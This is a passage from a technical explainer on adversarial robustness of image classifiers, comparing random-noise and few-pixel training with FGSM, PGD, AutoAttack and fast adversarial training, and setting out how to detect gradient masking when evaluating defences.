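| Up to 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| Up to 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

A change of up to 1.0 can turn a black pixel white, yet the attack still caused the classifier to mislabel nine out of ten images it had classified correctly. The test is severe because a perturbation of length 5 is almost three times as long as FGSM's at 8/255, so a modest gain in robustness at the usual ε might not show in the third column.

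Any gain in robustness should show in the last column, where the result for the heaviest noise is less discouraging. The average successful attack was slightly longer than with no noise, but Sutton and colleagues point out that this may be a side effect of the lower clean accuracy. Images close to the decision boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network is also likely to get them wrong before any attack, which removes them from the average.

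Most surprisingly, training with the lightest noise made this one-step attack more effective. Successful attacks became shorter for all nine pairs, and their average length fell by almost half. The boundary may have moved closer to the images, or the attack may have become better at finding it. The attack follows a single straight line, so it overestimates the margin whenever the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the nearest error. Light noise may have smoothed the loss and made the gradient a better guide, which would be the opposite of gradient masking.

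Repeating the experiments with noise drawn from a ball instead of a cube, with radii of 3.2, 16 and 32 to match the L2 sizes, gave nearly the same average clean accuracy and average attack length. The shape of dense noise therefore seems to matter little once its length is fixed, as one would expect because lengths concentrate in high dimensions.

Another of their experiments shows why training on noise gives a network so few errors to learn from. They took networks trained without noise and, for each image whose classification an attack could change, tried 2,000 random perturbations up to ten times as long as the attack. For one photograph of an aeroplane, the attack had a length of 0.39, and only 4 of the 2,000 random perturbations, with lengths close to 3.9, changed the network's answer. If such a network received one noisy copy of that photograph in each of 100 epochs, the chance that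 at least one copy caused an error would be only 18%.

### Smooth noise

Perlin noise forms smooth patterns in which neighbouring pixels change together. The products of these changes don't average to zero, as they would if the noise were independent at each pixel, so training on Perlin noise most heavily penalises the classifier's sensitivity to smooth patterns like those in the noise. This should help more against attacks made of such patterns than against others.

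Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Perlin Noise Improve Adversarial Robustness*, reported that an ImageNet classifier trained on Perlin noise from scratch stayed below 60% accuracy. They therefore took an already trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, and trained it on noisy images for two more epochs. This raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 59.5% under an attack that used Perlin noise, and from 0% to 14.8% under FGSM. Its accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%.

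The paper doesn't state ε for the gradient attacks, so these figures can't be compared directly with others. Tang and colleagues conclude that the method is not an effective defence against gradient-based attacks such as FGSM. They also tried adding Perlin noise to the attacked images at test time, which raised accuracy to 27.8% under FGSM and 22.7% under PGD. But they computed those attacks on the network without the added noise, so the attacker in this test didn't know about the defence. On CIFAR-10, adding noise at test time only reduced accuracy.

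### Noise inside the network

Researchers have continued to study random noise, partly because neurons in the brain are noisy. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added Gaussian noise to the outputs of a network's second convolutional layer instead of to the image. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They took an ordinary trained network, froze the layers up to the noisy one, and retrained the later layers on clean images with the noise switched on.

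They compared independent noise with structured noise, which has the same correlations between units as the changes that an attack causes in that layer. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.16, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack (2026) | No noise | Independent noise | Structured noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One gradient step | 16% | 35% | 50% |
| PGD | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| AutoPGD | 0% | 4% | 33% |
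| Square Attack | 6% | 59% | 75% |

AutoPGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Square Attack changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to an error, without using gradients.

Independent noise more than doubled the network's accuracy against a single-step attack but left it almost defenceless against AutoPGD. Accuracy also rose sharply under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't explain that gain. The gain may still not be evidence of real robustness, because the noisy layer appears to stay active during testing. The network would then give slightly different outputs each time it received the same image, making it harder to identify which squares had helped the attack.

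Preble and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the image itself, in both training and testing. With a standard deviation of 0.45, it performed about as well as structured noise against weak and moderate attacks. On a 784-pixel image, noise this heavy has a Euclidean length of about 12.6, nearly three times that of an FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.16. Accuracy also depended on which layer received the noise. Under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10, it was 50% with independent noise in the first convolutional layer and 26% with it in the second.

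Stronger noise clearly lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Ordinary adversarial training also worked better than structured noise, with 74% accuracy against PGD at ε = 0.1 compared with 57%.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the strength of the attack. Three of the experiments allow a direct comparison between one gradient step and many:

| Experiment | Accuracy under one step, without and with noise | Accuracy under many steps, without and with noise |
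| --- | --- | --- |
| Chernyak and colleagues, fresh uniform noise, CIFAR-10 | 46.4%, 51.6% | 0.1%, 4.2% |
| Tang and colleagues, Perlin noise, ImageNet | 0%, 14.8% | 0%, 0% |
| Preble and colleagues, independent noise in the second layer, Fashion-MNIST | 16%, 35% | 0%, 4% |

Both attacks in each row presumably had the same limit on the size of the perturbation. So if an image is classified correctly after FGSM's single step but not after PGD's many steps, some perturbation within the limit causes an error and FGSM failed to find it. In the first row, this was true of about 47% of test images with noise training and 46% without it. Noise training would therefore look moderately successful in a paper that reported only the FGSM column and unsuccessful in one that reported only the PGD column.

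The size of the noise explains the drop in clean accuracy better than it explains robustness. The clean accuracy of Sutton and colleagues' networks fell by one point with noise of up to 0.1 and by nine points with noise of up to 1.0. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues, who didn't test any attacks, saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave the lowest loss on clean test images, while a standard deviation of 0.5 raised the loss on both clean and noisy images.

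The results conflict most sharply on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues used uniform noise as wide as the attack's ε and got 9.6% accuracy under FGSM. Chernyak and colleagues also used uniform noise as wide as ε, with a slightly larger ε, and got 98.9%. Noise size can't explain the gap, because it was the same relative to ε in both experiments. The dataset and attack were also the same. The remaining differences are the type of network, the length of training and the use of ten fixed copies.

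Part of the gain on MNIST could be real, even though the PGD figures are unreliable. The networks may have learned to threshold their input, which is how Ford and colleagues explain the robustness of an adversarially trained digit network, citing earlier work. A threshold at 0.5 loses very little information on handwritten digits, where nearly all pixels are close to black or white, and it removes any noise of up to 0.3, along with any FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.3. Training with uniform noise therefore favours learning such a threshold. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 pushes about 5% of pixels across the threshold, which may be one reason it gave a worse result under FGSM. But thresholding would have helped the maxout network in much the same way in 2014, and that network didn't become robust, so thresholding is at best part of the explanation.

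This shortcut does not work on photographs, because intermediate brightness values carry information. Photographs also have more dimensions. Sutton and colleagues suggest that noise training may only help after a step that reduces the number of dimensions. Their suggestion fits the weak results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but they did not test it.

### What carries over to a few pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues' dot-product argument also applies to changing a few random pixels, when a program shifts each one up or down with equal probability. On MNIST, switching four pixels between black and white gives only 8% of the squared length of the ±0.25 noise. That noise lowered the FGSM error rate by at most three percentage points, so changing four pixels would have to work far better than dense noise of the same length to have a visible effect.

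On CIFAR-10 the L2 lengths are closer, at about 2.0 for Chernyak and colleagues' uniform noise and 1.73 for four pixels shifted by 0.5. When they drew new noise in each epoch, accuracy rose by about five points under FGSM and four under PGD. This result is probably the best available guide to how training with a few altered pixels might affect robustness on photographs, although it comes from a single run with dense noise. A small fall in robust accuracy is also possible, because Sutton and colleagues' lightest noise, with an average length of 3.2, made a one-step attack more effective.

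The large gains from fixed copies are unlikely to carry over to training with only a few altered pixels per image. Every copy in that experiment had noise on all 3,072 values, whereas ten fixed copies with four altered pixels each would change at most 40 of an image's 1,024 positions throughout training. On MNIST, the most plausible way for random noise to produce real resistance to FGSM is by teaching the network to threshold pixel values. Few-pixel changes wouldn't teach the network to do this, because a pixel that switches from black to white crosses any threshold.

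In some of their networks, Preble and colleagues based the structure of the internal noise on how the second layer responded to random changes in the image rather than to an attack. When those changes were Gaussian noise, the networks resisted attacks about as well as networks with structure taken from an attack, and did slightly better under AutoPGD at ε = 0.18 (33% against 25%). The benefit was smaller with impulse noise, a sparse noise that alters a random subset of pixels. Impulse noise therefore seems to disturb the second layer in ways that overlap less with the effects of an attack, which is a modest reason to prefer dense noise to sparse noise for this purpose.

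## Testing whether a gain against the gradient-sign attack is real

A network can classify an image correctly under FGSM because it makes no errors within ε of the image, or because the input gradient pointed the attack in the wrong direction. With gradient masking, the errors are still there but the gradient no longer leads to them. High accuracy under FGSM doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The noise experiments have already shown how far accuracy under one gradient step can exceed accuracy under many.

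### How a gradient stops leading to errors

Multiplying every weight by 100 stops FGSM from working on the four-pixel classifier used earlier, without moving its decision boundary. The image's score rises from 0.5 to 50, which puts the probability of A so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to exactly 1. The input gradient is −(1 − P) times the weights, so every entry becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. But the margin is still 0.0625, and the classifier still gets the earlier attacked image, (0.6, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5), wrong, with a score of −30.

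FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so small entries don't hinder it, but entries that round to exactly zero do. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence in which nearly all the gradient entries were zero and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. They divided the network's logits (the raw scores that it converts into probabilities) by a constant, which doesn't change the network's answers. This restored the gradient, and PGD found many more errors. Few-pixel training could also produce zero gradients if it reuses fixed altered copies, because a network can memorise them.

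The loss can also be steep and misleading. Suppose that brightening one pixel by up to 0.005 lowers the loss slightly, and brightening it further raises the loss until the label changes at 0.02. Darkening the pixel raises the loss a little but never changes the label. At the original image, the gradient points towards darkening, so FGSM with ε = 0.03 darkens the pixel and misses the error that brightening it by 0.02 would cause.

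A network can lower its loss on FGSM images by removing the nearby errors, or by bending the loss surface around each image so that FGSM produces weak perturbations. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training on single-step attacks can cause this bending. They examined an Inception v3 network for ImageNet that had trained on a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely label. This attack reached about 19% of the loss that an iterative attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the trained network. The trained network's gradient was larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so a flatter loss surface doesn't explain the drop.

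Their remedy was to take a small random step before computing the gradient:

x' = x + α·sign(random noise)

x_adv = x' + (ε − α)·sign(∇L(x'))

The two steps together still change no value by more than ε. In the one-pixel example, with α = 0.015, a random step towards brightening lands beyond the dip. The gradient there points towards further brightening, and the second step crosses the boundary. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16/256, with α set to half of ε:

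| Attack (2017) | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on single-step attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| One gradient step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

An attack that uses half its budget on a random direction raises the trained network's error rate to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps do, although the network seems almost unaffected by a single gradient step. The last row also casts doubt on the gain. Images made on a different network should work less well than images made on the target itself, as they do for the ordinary network, but they work better on the trained network.

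Random few-pixel training doesn't reward the network for bending the surface in this way, because the altered pixels don't depend on the gradient. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that randomly dropping input pixels even reduced the problem in some of their FGSM-trained networks. This form of masking therefore seems less likely here than excessive confidence, but only testing can rule out either.

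Zero gradients don't prove masking either. A digit classifier that thresholds its pixels at 0.5 has a zero gradient at every pure black pixel, but if the digits are purely black and white, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 causes no new errors. The only convincing proof of masking is finding errors that the gradient attack missed.

### How common the problem was

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set for an attacker.

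Two of the broken defences used random deletion. The first zeroed randomly chosen units inside the network during classification, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031 with a multi-step attack that averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each step. They also broke the second, which dropped random pixels from the image and filled the gaps by smoothing.

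A network that trains on altered pixels but classifies unaltered images has no randomness for an attacker to average out, unless the programmer accidentally leaves the altering function on during testing. That mistake is worth checking for first when a result looks too good.

### The case of clean logit pairing

Clean logit pairing resembles few-pixel training more than those defences do. It is cheap, it works only during training, it uses no attack, and its best results depended on noisy training images. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, introduced it as a control experiment for a more expensive method. It takes two random training images, usually from different classes, and adds a penalty for the difference between their logits:

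λ·‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

Here f(x) is the list of logits and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises the size of the logits directly. It is not obvious why making a 3 and a 7 produce similar logits should protect either of them, and the researchers wrote that the result surprised them. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, logit squeezing with Gaussian noise scored 86.4% under 40 steps of PGD, against 93.2% for adversarial training. Gaussian noise alone raised accuracy from almost zero to about 25%, which Kannan and colleagues took as a hint that other simple changes to training might also bring robustness.

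Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such networks again, since the originals weren't public, and attacked them harder. They used 1,000 test images and kept the most harmful result for each image:

| Accuracy on MNIST, ε = 0.3 (2018) | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 larger steps | The same from 10,000 starts | SPSA, without gradients |
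| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Clean logit pairing with noise | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing with noise | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by comparing its values at randomly altered images, so it needs only the network's outputs.

Plots of the loss around the test images showed why restarts mattered so much. The paired network's loss surface had many small peaks, and each PGD run climbed the nearest one and stopped. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to an error, a single run nearly always fails, but at least one of 10,000 runs succeeds with a probability of 99.995%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the same attack with many restarts reduced accuracy from 27.0% to 1.7% for logit squeezing and from 2.8% to 0.0% for clean logit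 pairing.

The retrained networks weren't perfect copies. Logit squeezing scored 70.6% in the new experiments and 86.4% in the old ones under roughly the same attack, but that gap is small compared with the fall to 5.0%. Running 200 steps 10,000 times takes two million gradient computations per image, more than most attackers would bother with. But Athalye and colleagues argue convincingly that a defence isn't more robust than another with the same errors just because it takes ten times as long to attack. The adversarially trained network scored 88.0% under the same attack.

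The result most relevant to random pixels is the 25% for Gaussian noise alone. It is unclear whether this is a small real gain or the effect of another jagged loss surface, because Mosbach and colleagues report no figures for a network trained on noise without a logit penalty.

### A protocol for random few-pixel training

The tester should write down the claim before training anything. The claim might be that, on CIFAR-10, altering four random pixels per training image raises accuracy against an attacker who knows the network's weights and can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Most of the steps below follow advice from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

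1. Train four kinds of network with the same architecture, number of updates and ordinary augmentation: an undefended one, one with few-pixel changes, one with Gaussian noise of the same L2 size (σ = 0.031 for four pixels shifted by 0.5), and one with adversarial training. Use at least five random seeds for each.
2. Measure clean accuracy.
3. Run FGSM at a range of ε, such as 1/255, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255, 16/255 and upwards to 0.5.
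4. Run FGSM again after a random step, several times per image.
5. Run PGD with at least 100 steps and ten random starts, trying several step sizes. Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling.
6. Make adversarial images on the undefended and adversarially trained networks and show them to the few-pixel network.
7. Run an attack that uses no gradients, such as SPSA, and one that sees only the predicted label.
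8. Run AutoAttack.
9. Count an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every attack.

The undefended and adversarially trained networks help check the attacks as well as the defence. PGD at 8/255 should reduce the undefended network's accuracy to almost zero and the adversarially trained network's to about the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured. If the undefended network still classifies many images correctly, the attack code is faulty. The network trained on Gaussian noise shows whether concentrating the change in a few pixels matters, or whether any noise of the same length works as well.

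Each method needs several seeds because networks differ by chance. Chernyak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks had a standard deviation of 2.7 points under FGSM. With that spread and five seeds per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 2.7 × √(2/5), or 1.7 points, so a gain below about four points would be inconclusive. Twenty seeds per method would lower the threshold to about 1.7 points. In *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) set a good example by training pairs of networks that differed only in the component under test, five times each, and applying a significance test designed for repeated training runs.

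The same experiments show why step 7 matters. Schwinn and colleagues report that networks trained on FGSM with a random start often resisted gradient attacks strongly but had no resistance to SPSA. At their settings of 100 steps and 2,048 samples, SPSA needs at least 200,000 network evaluations per image, so they ran it on 1,000 images instead of the whole test set.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, which stops a tester from choosing weak ones by accident. Two are forms of AutoPGD. It begins with a step of 2ε and pauses at set checkpoints. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far. One form uses the ordinary loss. The other builds on this one:

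DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, max z_i is the largest logit among the wrong labels, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100, which disabled FGSM on the toy classifier, leaves this loss unchanged because it scales the numerator and denominator equally. The remaining attacks are FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

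Croce and Hein ran this combination on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 classifiers. They reasonably recommend the combination as the minimum test for a new defence. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, covered more than 120 defences by 2022. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each defence's AutoAttack accuracy beside the best known estimate of its accuracy under attack, which can be lower if another attack does better.

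Step 9 can change the result substantially. If FGSM and a transfer attack each leave 60% of images correctly classified but fool the classifier on entirely different images, only 20% survive both attacks.

Any real gain from few-pixel training is likely to be small, and a test at ε = 8/255 could miss it, because strong attacks may reduce both the undefended and the few-pixel network to 0% accuracy. A better test is to find the smallest ε that fools each network on each image, by repeatedly halving the interval between an ε that works and one that doesn't, and then compare the medians. If the median is 0.5/255 for the undefended network and 0.7/255 for the few-pixel network, the training has moved the decision boundary outwards, even though the network is still useless against an attack at 8/255.

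### Warning signs

Any of these observations suggests that an attack is missing errors:

| Observation | Why it is suspicious |
| --- | --- |
| FGSM fools images that PGD at the same ε does not | PGD can make the same change and has many more tries |
| Images made on another network work better than images made on this one | Knowing the weights should help the attacker |
| An attack without gradients finds errors that PGD missed | The gradient contains more information than the outputs alone |
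| Random noise within ε finds errors that PGD missed | Random directions are nearly always much worse than the gradient's |
| A larger ε doesn't lower accuracy | The larger limit includes every perturbation that the smaller one allowed |
| Accuracy stays above chance at ε = 0.5 | The attacker can turn every image into the same grey square |
| More steps or restarts keep lowering accuracy | The attack hasn't finished |

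If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes, changes of this size can cause errors on at least 90% of the images. If PGD still leaves 30% classified correctly, it has missed errors on at least 20% of the images. FGSM is a poor attack for this check because one very large step can overshoot the errors, even on an ordinary network.

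A further sign can be a gap that opens during training between the loss on FGSM images and the loss on PGD images. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared these losses as a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10. With FGSM training, they were close at first and far apart at the end, while with PGD training they stayed close throughout. Logging both losses on a few hundred validation images after each epoch would take little compute, and would also help the tester detect catastrophic overfitting when combining few-pixel changes with FGSM training.

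These signs need some judgement. In the MNIST results for logit pairing, SPSA gave a clear warning by fooling far more images than PGD with default settings (44.8% accuracy against 62.4%). The warning disappeared once PGD took more and larger steps and easily beat SPSA, although a single run still missed errors on about a quarter of the images. The adversarially trained network showed the same sign faintly, with 92.9% accuracy under SPSA and 95.2% under default PGD. So a difference of two points is a reason to tune the attack better, and finding no difference doesn't prove that the defence works. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a useless defence could pass every item on their own checklist.

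Researchers sometimes skip the checks by declaring them out of scope. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers replied that their threat model covered only gradient-based attacks, which excluded attacks without gradients and even random noise. That reply misunderstands the purpose of these other attacks, which can show that the gradient attack isn't working. Even someone who worries only about attackers with full access to the weights therefore needs them.

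### One reported gain, worked through

In *Patch augmentation*, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03 rose from 13.8% to 20.1% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.138 × 0.862/1,000 + 0.201 × 0.799/1,000) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. The gain of 6.3 points is 3.8 times as large, and a 95% interval runs from about 3.0 to 9.6. The formula treats the two results as coming from separate sets of images. Both networks received the same ones, which usually makes the true error somewhat smaller. Luck in the choice of images is therefore a poor explanation.

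Chance differences between training runs are harder to rule out, because each figure seems to come from a single network. If such networks vary as much as Chernyak and colleagues' did, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.7 × √2, or 3.8 points. A gain of 6.3 points is only 1.7 times that.

Clean accuracy also rose, from 80.9% to 86.8%, which by itself would raise accuracy under attack. FGSM at ε = 0.03 left the ordinary network with about 17% of its correct answers and the patch-trained network with about 23%. If the patch-trained network had also kept only 17%, its higher clean accuracy would have added about 1 point of the 6.3-point gain. The same calculation at ε = 0.001, using the fraction the ordinary network kept there, gives almost 5 of the 8.2 points, so most of the gain at the smaller ε may have little to do with resisting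 attacks. The baseline was trained without augmentation, and routine cropping and mirroring might have produced part of the improvement.

When the method pastes in a patch from another training image, it also mixes the two images' labels by area, so a patch that covers a quarter of the image gets a quarter of the label. Mixing the labels discourages extreme confidence, which complicates the question of masking. If the ordinary network was so confident that some of its gradients vanished, FGSM would have been less effective against it, and the reported gain would be too small. If training with patches made the loss surface more jagged, the reported gain would be too large. Testing with FGSM alone can't show which of these happened.

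Earlier work reported that mixup, a related method that blends two whole images and their labels, improves robustness. But when Kannan and colleagues attacked a mixup-trained ImageNet network with PGD, its accuracy was 0.1%. This is a discouraging hint, although it doesn't settle what would happen to patches on CIFAR-10, because the dataset and network were different and the attack's limit was probably about twice as large.

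Four additions to the experiment would mostly settle whether the gain is real. The first is to train at least five networks of each kind and test them on all 10,000 images, which would reduce the sampling error to about half a percentage point and measure the variation between runs. The second is to train networks with cropping and mirroring, and networks with patches but unmixed labels, to separate the effect of the patches from other effects. The third is to use PGD with restarts and AutoAttack to find the smallest ε at which an attack succeeds on each image. The fourth is to test each kind of network on adversarial images made using the other kind.

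If the median smallest ε is clearly larger for the patch-trained networks, and neither transferred images nor gradient-free attacks find closer errors, their margins have probably grown. If the medians are about equal, patches improved accuracy under FGSM without moving the decision boundary. If images made on the ordinary networks fool the patch-trained ones more often than their own FGSM images do, gradient masking probably explains the gain. The original experiments used small residual networks and a single graphics card, so anyone who wants to rely on the result can readily run the missing tests.

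## Choosing between random pixels and other defences

Training on images with a few randomly altered pixels adds almost no computation, so an alternative defence has to add little as well. Adversarial training was far too slow for this until *Fast is better than free* cut it to minutes by computing only one gradient step per image, from a randomly shifted starting point. This method also alters pixels at random, but it doesn't rely on those changes for its protection.

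### One gradient step from a random start

For each batch, the training program does the following:

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the shifted image, and move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Reset any value that is now more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value.
4. Train on the result with the correct label.

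This takes two rounds of backpropagation per batch instead of one, so an epoch costs about as much as two ordinary epochs. Besides the six-minute run mentioned earlier, the paper reports a fuller comparison, which used 50 steps of PGD with ten random starts:

| Training on CIFAR-10 (2020) | Clean | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
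| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

The paper says the random-start method is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the 45.8% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for PGD training in 2017, but PGD training with the same speed-ups (a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic) was almost five percentage points better than the random-start method.

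The two rows with 0.0% show catastrophic overfitting. Clean accuracy is high, but PGD fools the network on every image. When FGSM starts from the unaltered image, it changes nearly every value by exactly ε. The network can learn to classify those images correctly while still misclassifying images with smaller changes. A random start makes this harder because it leaves many values changed by less than ε. A step of 16/255 removes this benefit because it carries every value to the limit or past it, and the reset then leaves them all changed by exactly ε again.

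A random start doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In *Make Some Noise*, De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) trained networks with the recommended settings, and they collapsed at 6/255 on SVHN and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where the 2020 paper had measured 46% robust accuracy. Anyone using the method should therefore run PGD on some validation images after every epoch.

### Stronger noise before the gradient step

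De Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM, which treats the noise as ordinary augmentation and then attacks the noisy image:

x_aug = x + η, with every entry of η drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε

x' = x_aug + ε·sign(∇L(x_aug))

The noise is twice as strong as before, and the total change to each pixel value is no longer clipped to at most ε afterwards. Clipping weakens the gradient step. Suppose the step pushes a value up by ε. With noise of up to ε, clipping cuts off part of the step whenever the noise has already pushed the same way, so the step contributes only 0.75ε on average. With noise of up to 2ε, it contributes 0.5ε on average. Without clipping, it always contributes the full ε. In experiments, clipping clearly lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it more as the noise grew.

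The methods differ in only a few lines:

| Step | Random few-pixel training | FGSM training | Random-start FGSM | N-FGSM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random change | New values for a few pixels | None | Up to ε on every value | Up to 2ε on every value |
| Gradient step | None | ε | ε or 1.25ε | ε |
| Reset to within ε | No | Not needed | Yes | No |
| Backpropagation rounds per batch | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

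At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM without its gradient step is training on fresh uniform noise of up to 16/255. Chernyak and colleagues tested that noise in 2021, and their networks scored 4.2% under 100 steps of PGD. Without its noise, N-FGSM is plain FGSM training, which scored 0%. These figures come from different networks and training schedules, but full N-FGSM scores 44% or more, and that gap is too large for those differences to matter much. The noise stops the training from collapsing, while the protection comes from the gradient step, which random few-pixel training lacks.

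It isn't fully clear why the noise works. After a collapse, the loss has a sharp peak along the direction of the FGSM step, so the attack no longer finds the errors. De Jorge and colleagues plotted the loss around images and found it distorted after FGSM and random-start training but smooth after N-FGSM. A plausible reason is that strong noise spreads the attacked images so widely that bending the loss surface in any one place does little to lower the training loss. N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign, a method that penalises such bending directly, with a third of the compute.

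Changing a small share of the pixels might have some of the same effect. In the masking experiments described earlier, hiding a tenth of the pixels before each FGSM step delayed the collapse. Changing only four pixels would probably not be enough, though nobody seems to have tested this.

In CIFAR-100 tests reported by *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% at one of four noise magnitudes, where PGD training kept 4.1%. Catastrophic overfitting also remains a problem. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a strong fast method that collapses in half of its runs. With a guard against collapse, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about as good as multi-step training.

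### Random changes when the network classifies

Another family of defences alters the image at classification time. The closest to the few-pixel recipe is pixel deflection, a 2018 method that overwrites random pixels with their neighbours and then smooths the image. The idea is that an adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern, so a little random damage should break it. This works against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Later in 2018, Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini reduced pixel deflection's accuracy to 0% using existing attack techniques that took the defence into account.

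In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) found the same weakness across many such defences. When the attacker assumed no defence, adding noise at classification raised accuracy from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Compression and colour reduction did about as well, and the size of the change mattered far more than its type.

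That similarity helps the attacker, who can prepare for one kind of noise and beat the others too. In this test, the attacker allowed for Laplace noise (a distribution with more large values than Gaussian noise) using a single adaptive step:

| Noise added at classification (CIFAR-10, 2020) | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy if the attacker assumes Laplace noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 92.5% | 23.8% |
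| Uniform | 91.6% | 39.2% |
| Laplace | 91.4% | 46.7% |

More adaptive steps reduced accuracy to 0%. Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that these defences offer almost no robustness to an adaptive attacker unless the network has also trained on the same random changes.

RobustNet adds noise before every convolutional layer in both training and testing, but it is hard to tell how much of its robustness is real. Averaging the gradient over ten random draws lowered its accuracy by about 10% compared with ordinary PGD, and further draws helped the attack less and less. An attack that doesn't use gradients also failed, but possibly because it follows the decision boundary, which in RobustNet changes at random with every query.

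Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, measured the same effect with Gaussian noise in both training and testing. A bilateral filter smooths an image while keeping its edges sharp. The last column uses an attack that averages over the random draws:

| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03 (2026) | Clean | FGSM | Standard L∞ attack | Averaging attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
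| Ordinary network | 74.5% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| With noise | 68.5% | 22.8% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| With noise, then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The standard L∞ attack was stronger than FGSM on the ordinary network but weaker on both noisy ones, which suggests that randomness was interfering with it. Averaging removed about half of the apparent robustness. The remaining robustness, 12% from noise alone, came with a six-point drop in clean accuracy.

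Random noise seems more useful when combined with adversarial training. When Stalder and colleagues added noise and filtering to an adversarially trained network, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 58.3% to 67.2%. Accuracy was 62.4% under a version of AutoAttack that averages over the randomness, so the gain was less than half as large. They don't report how much accuracy varied between runs for these networks.

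### Why a vote over noisy copies comes with a proof

Defenders can also use averaging. In randomised smoothing, the program makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved a lower bound on how far an attacker has to move the image to change that answer.

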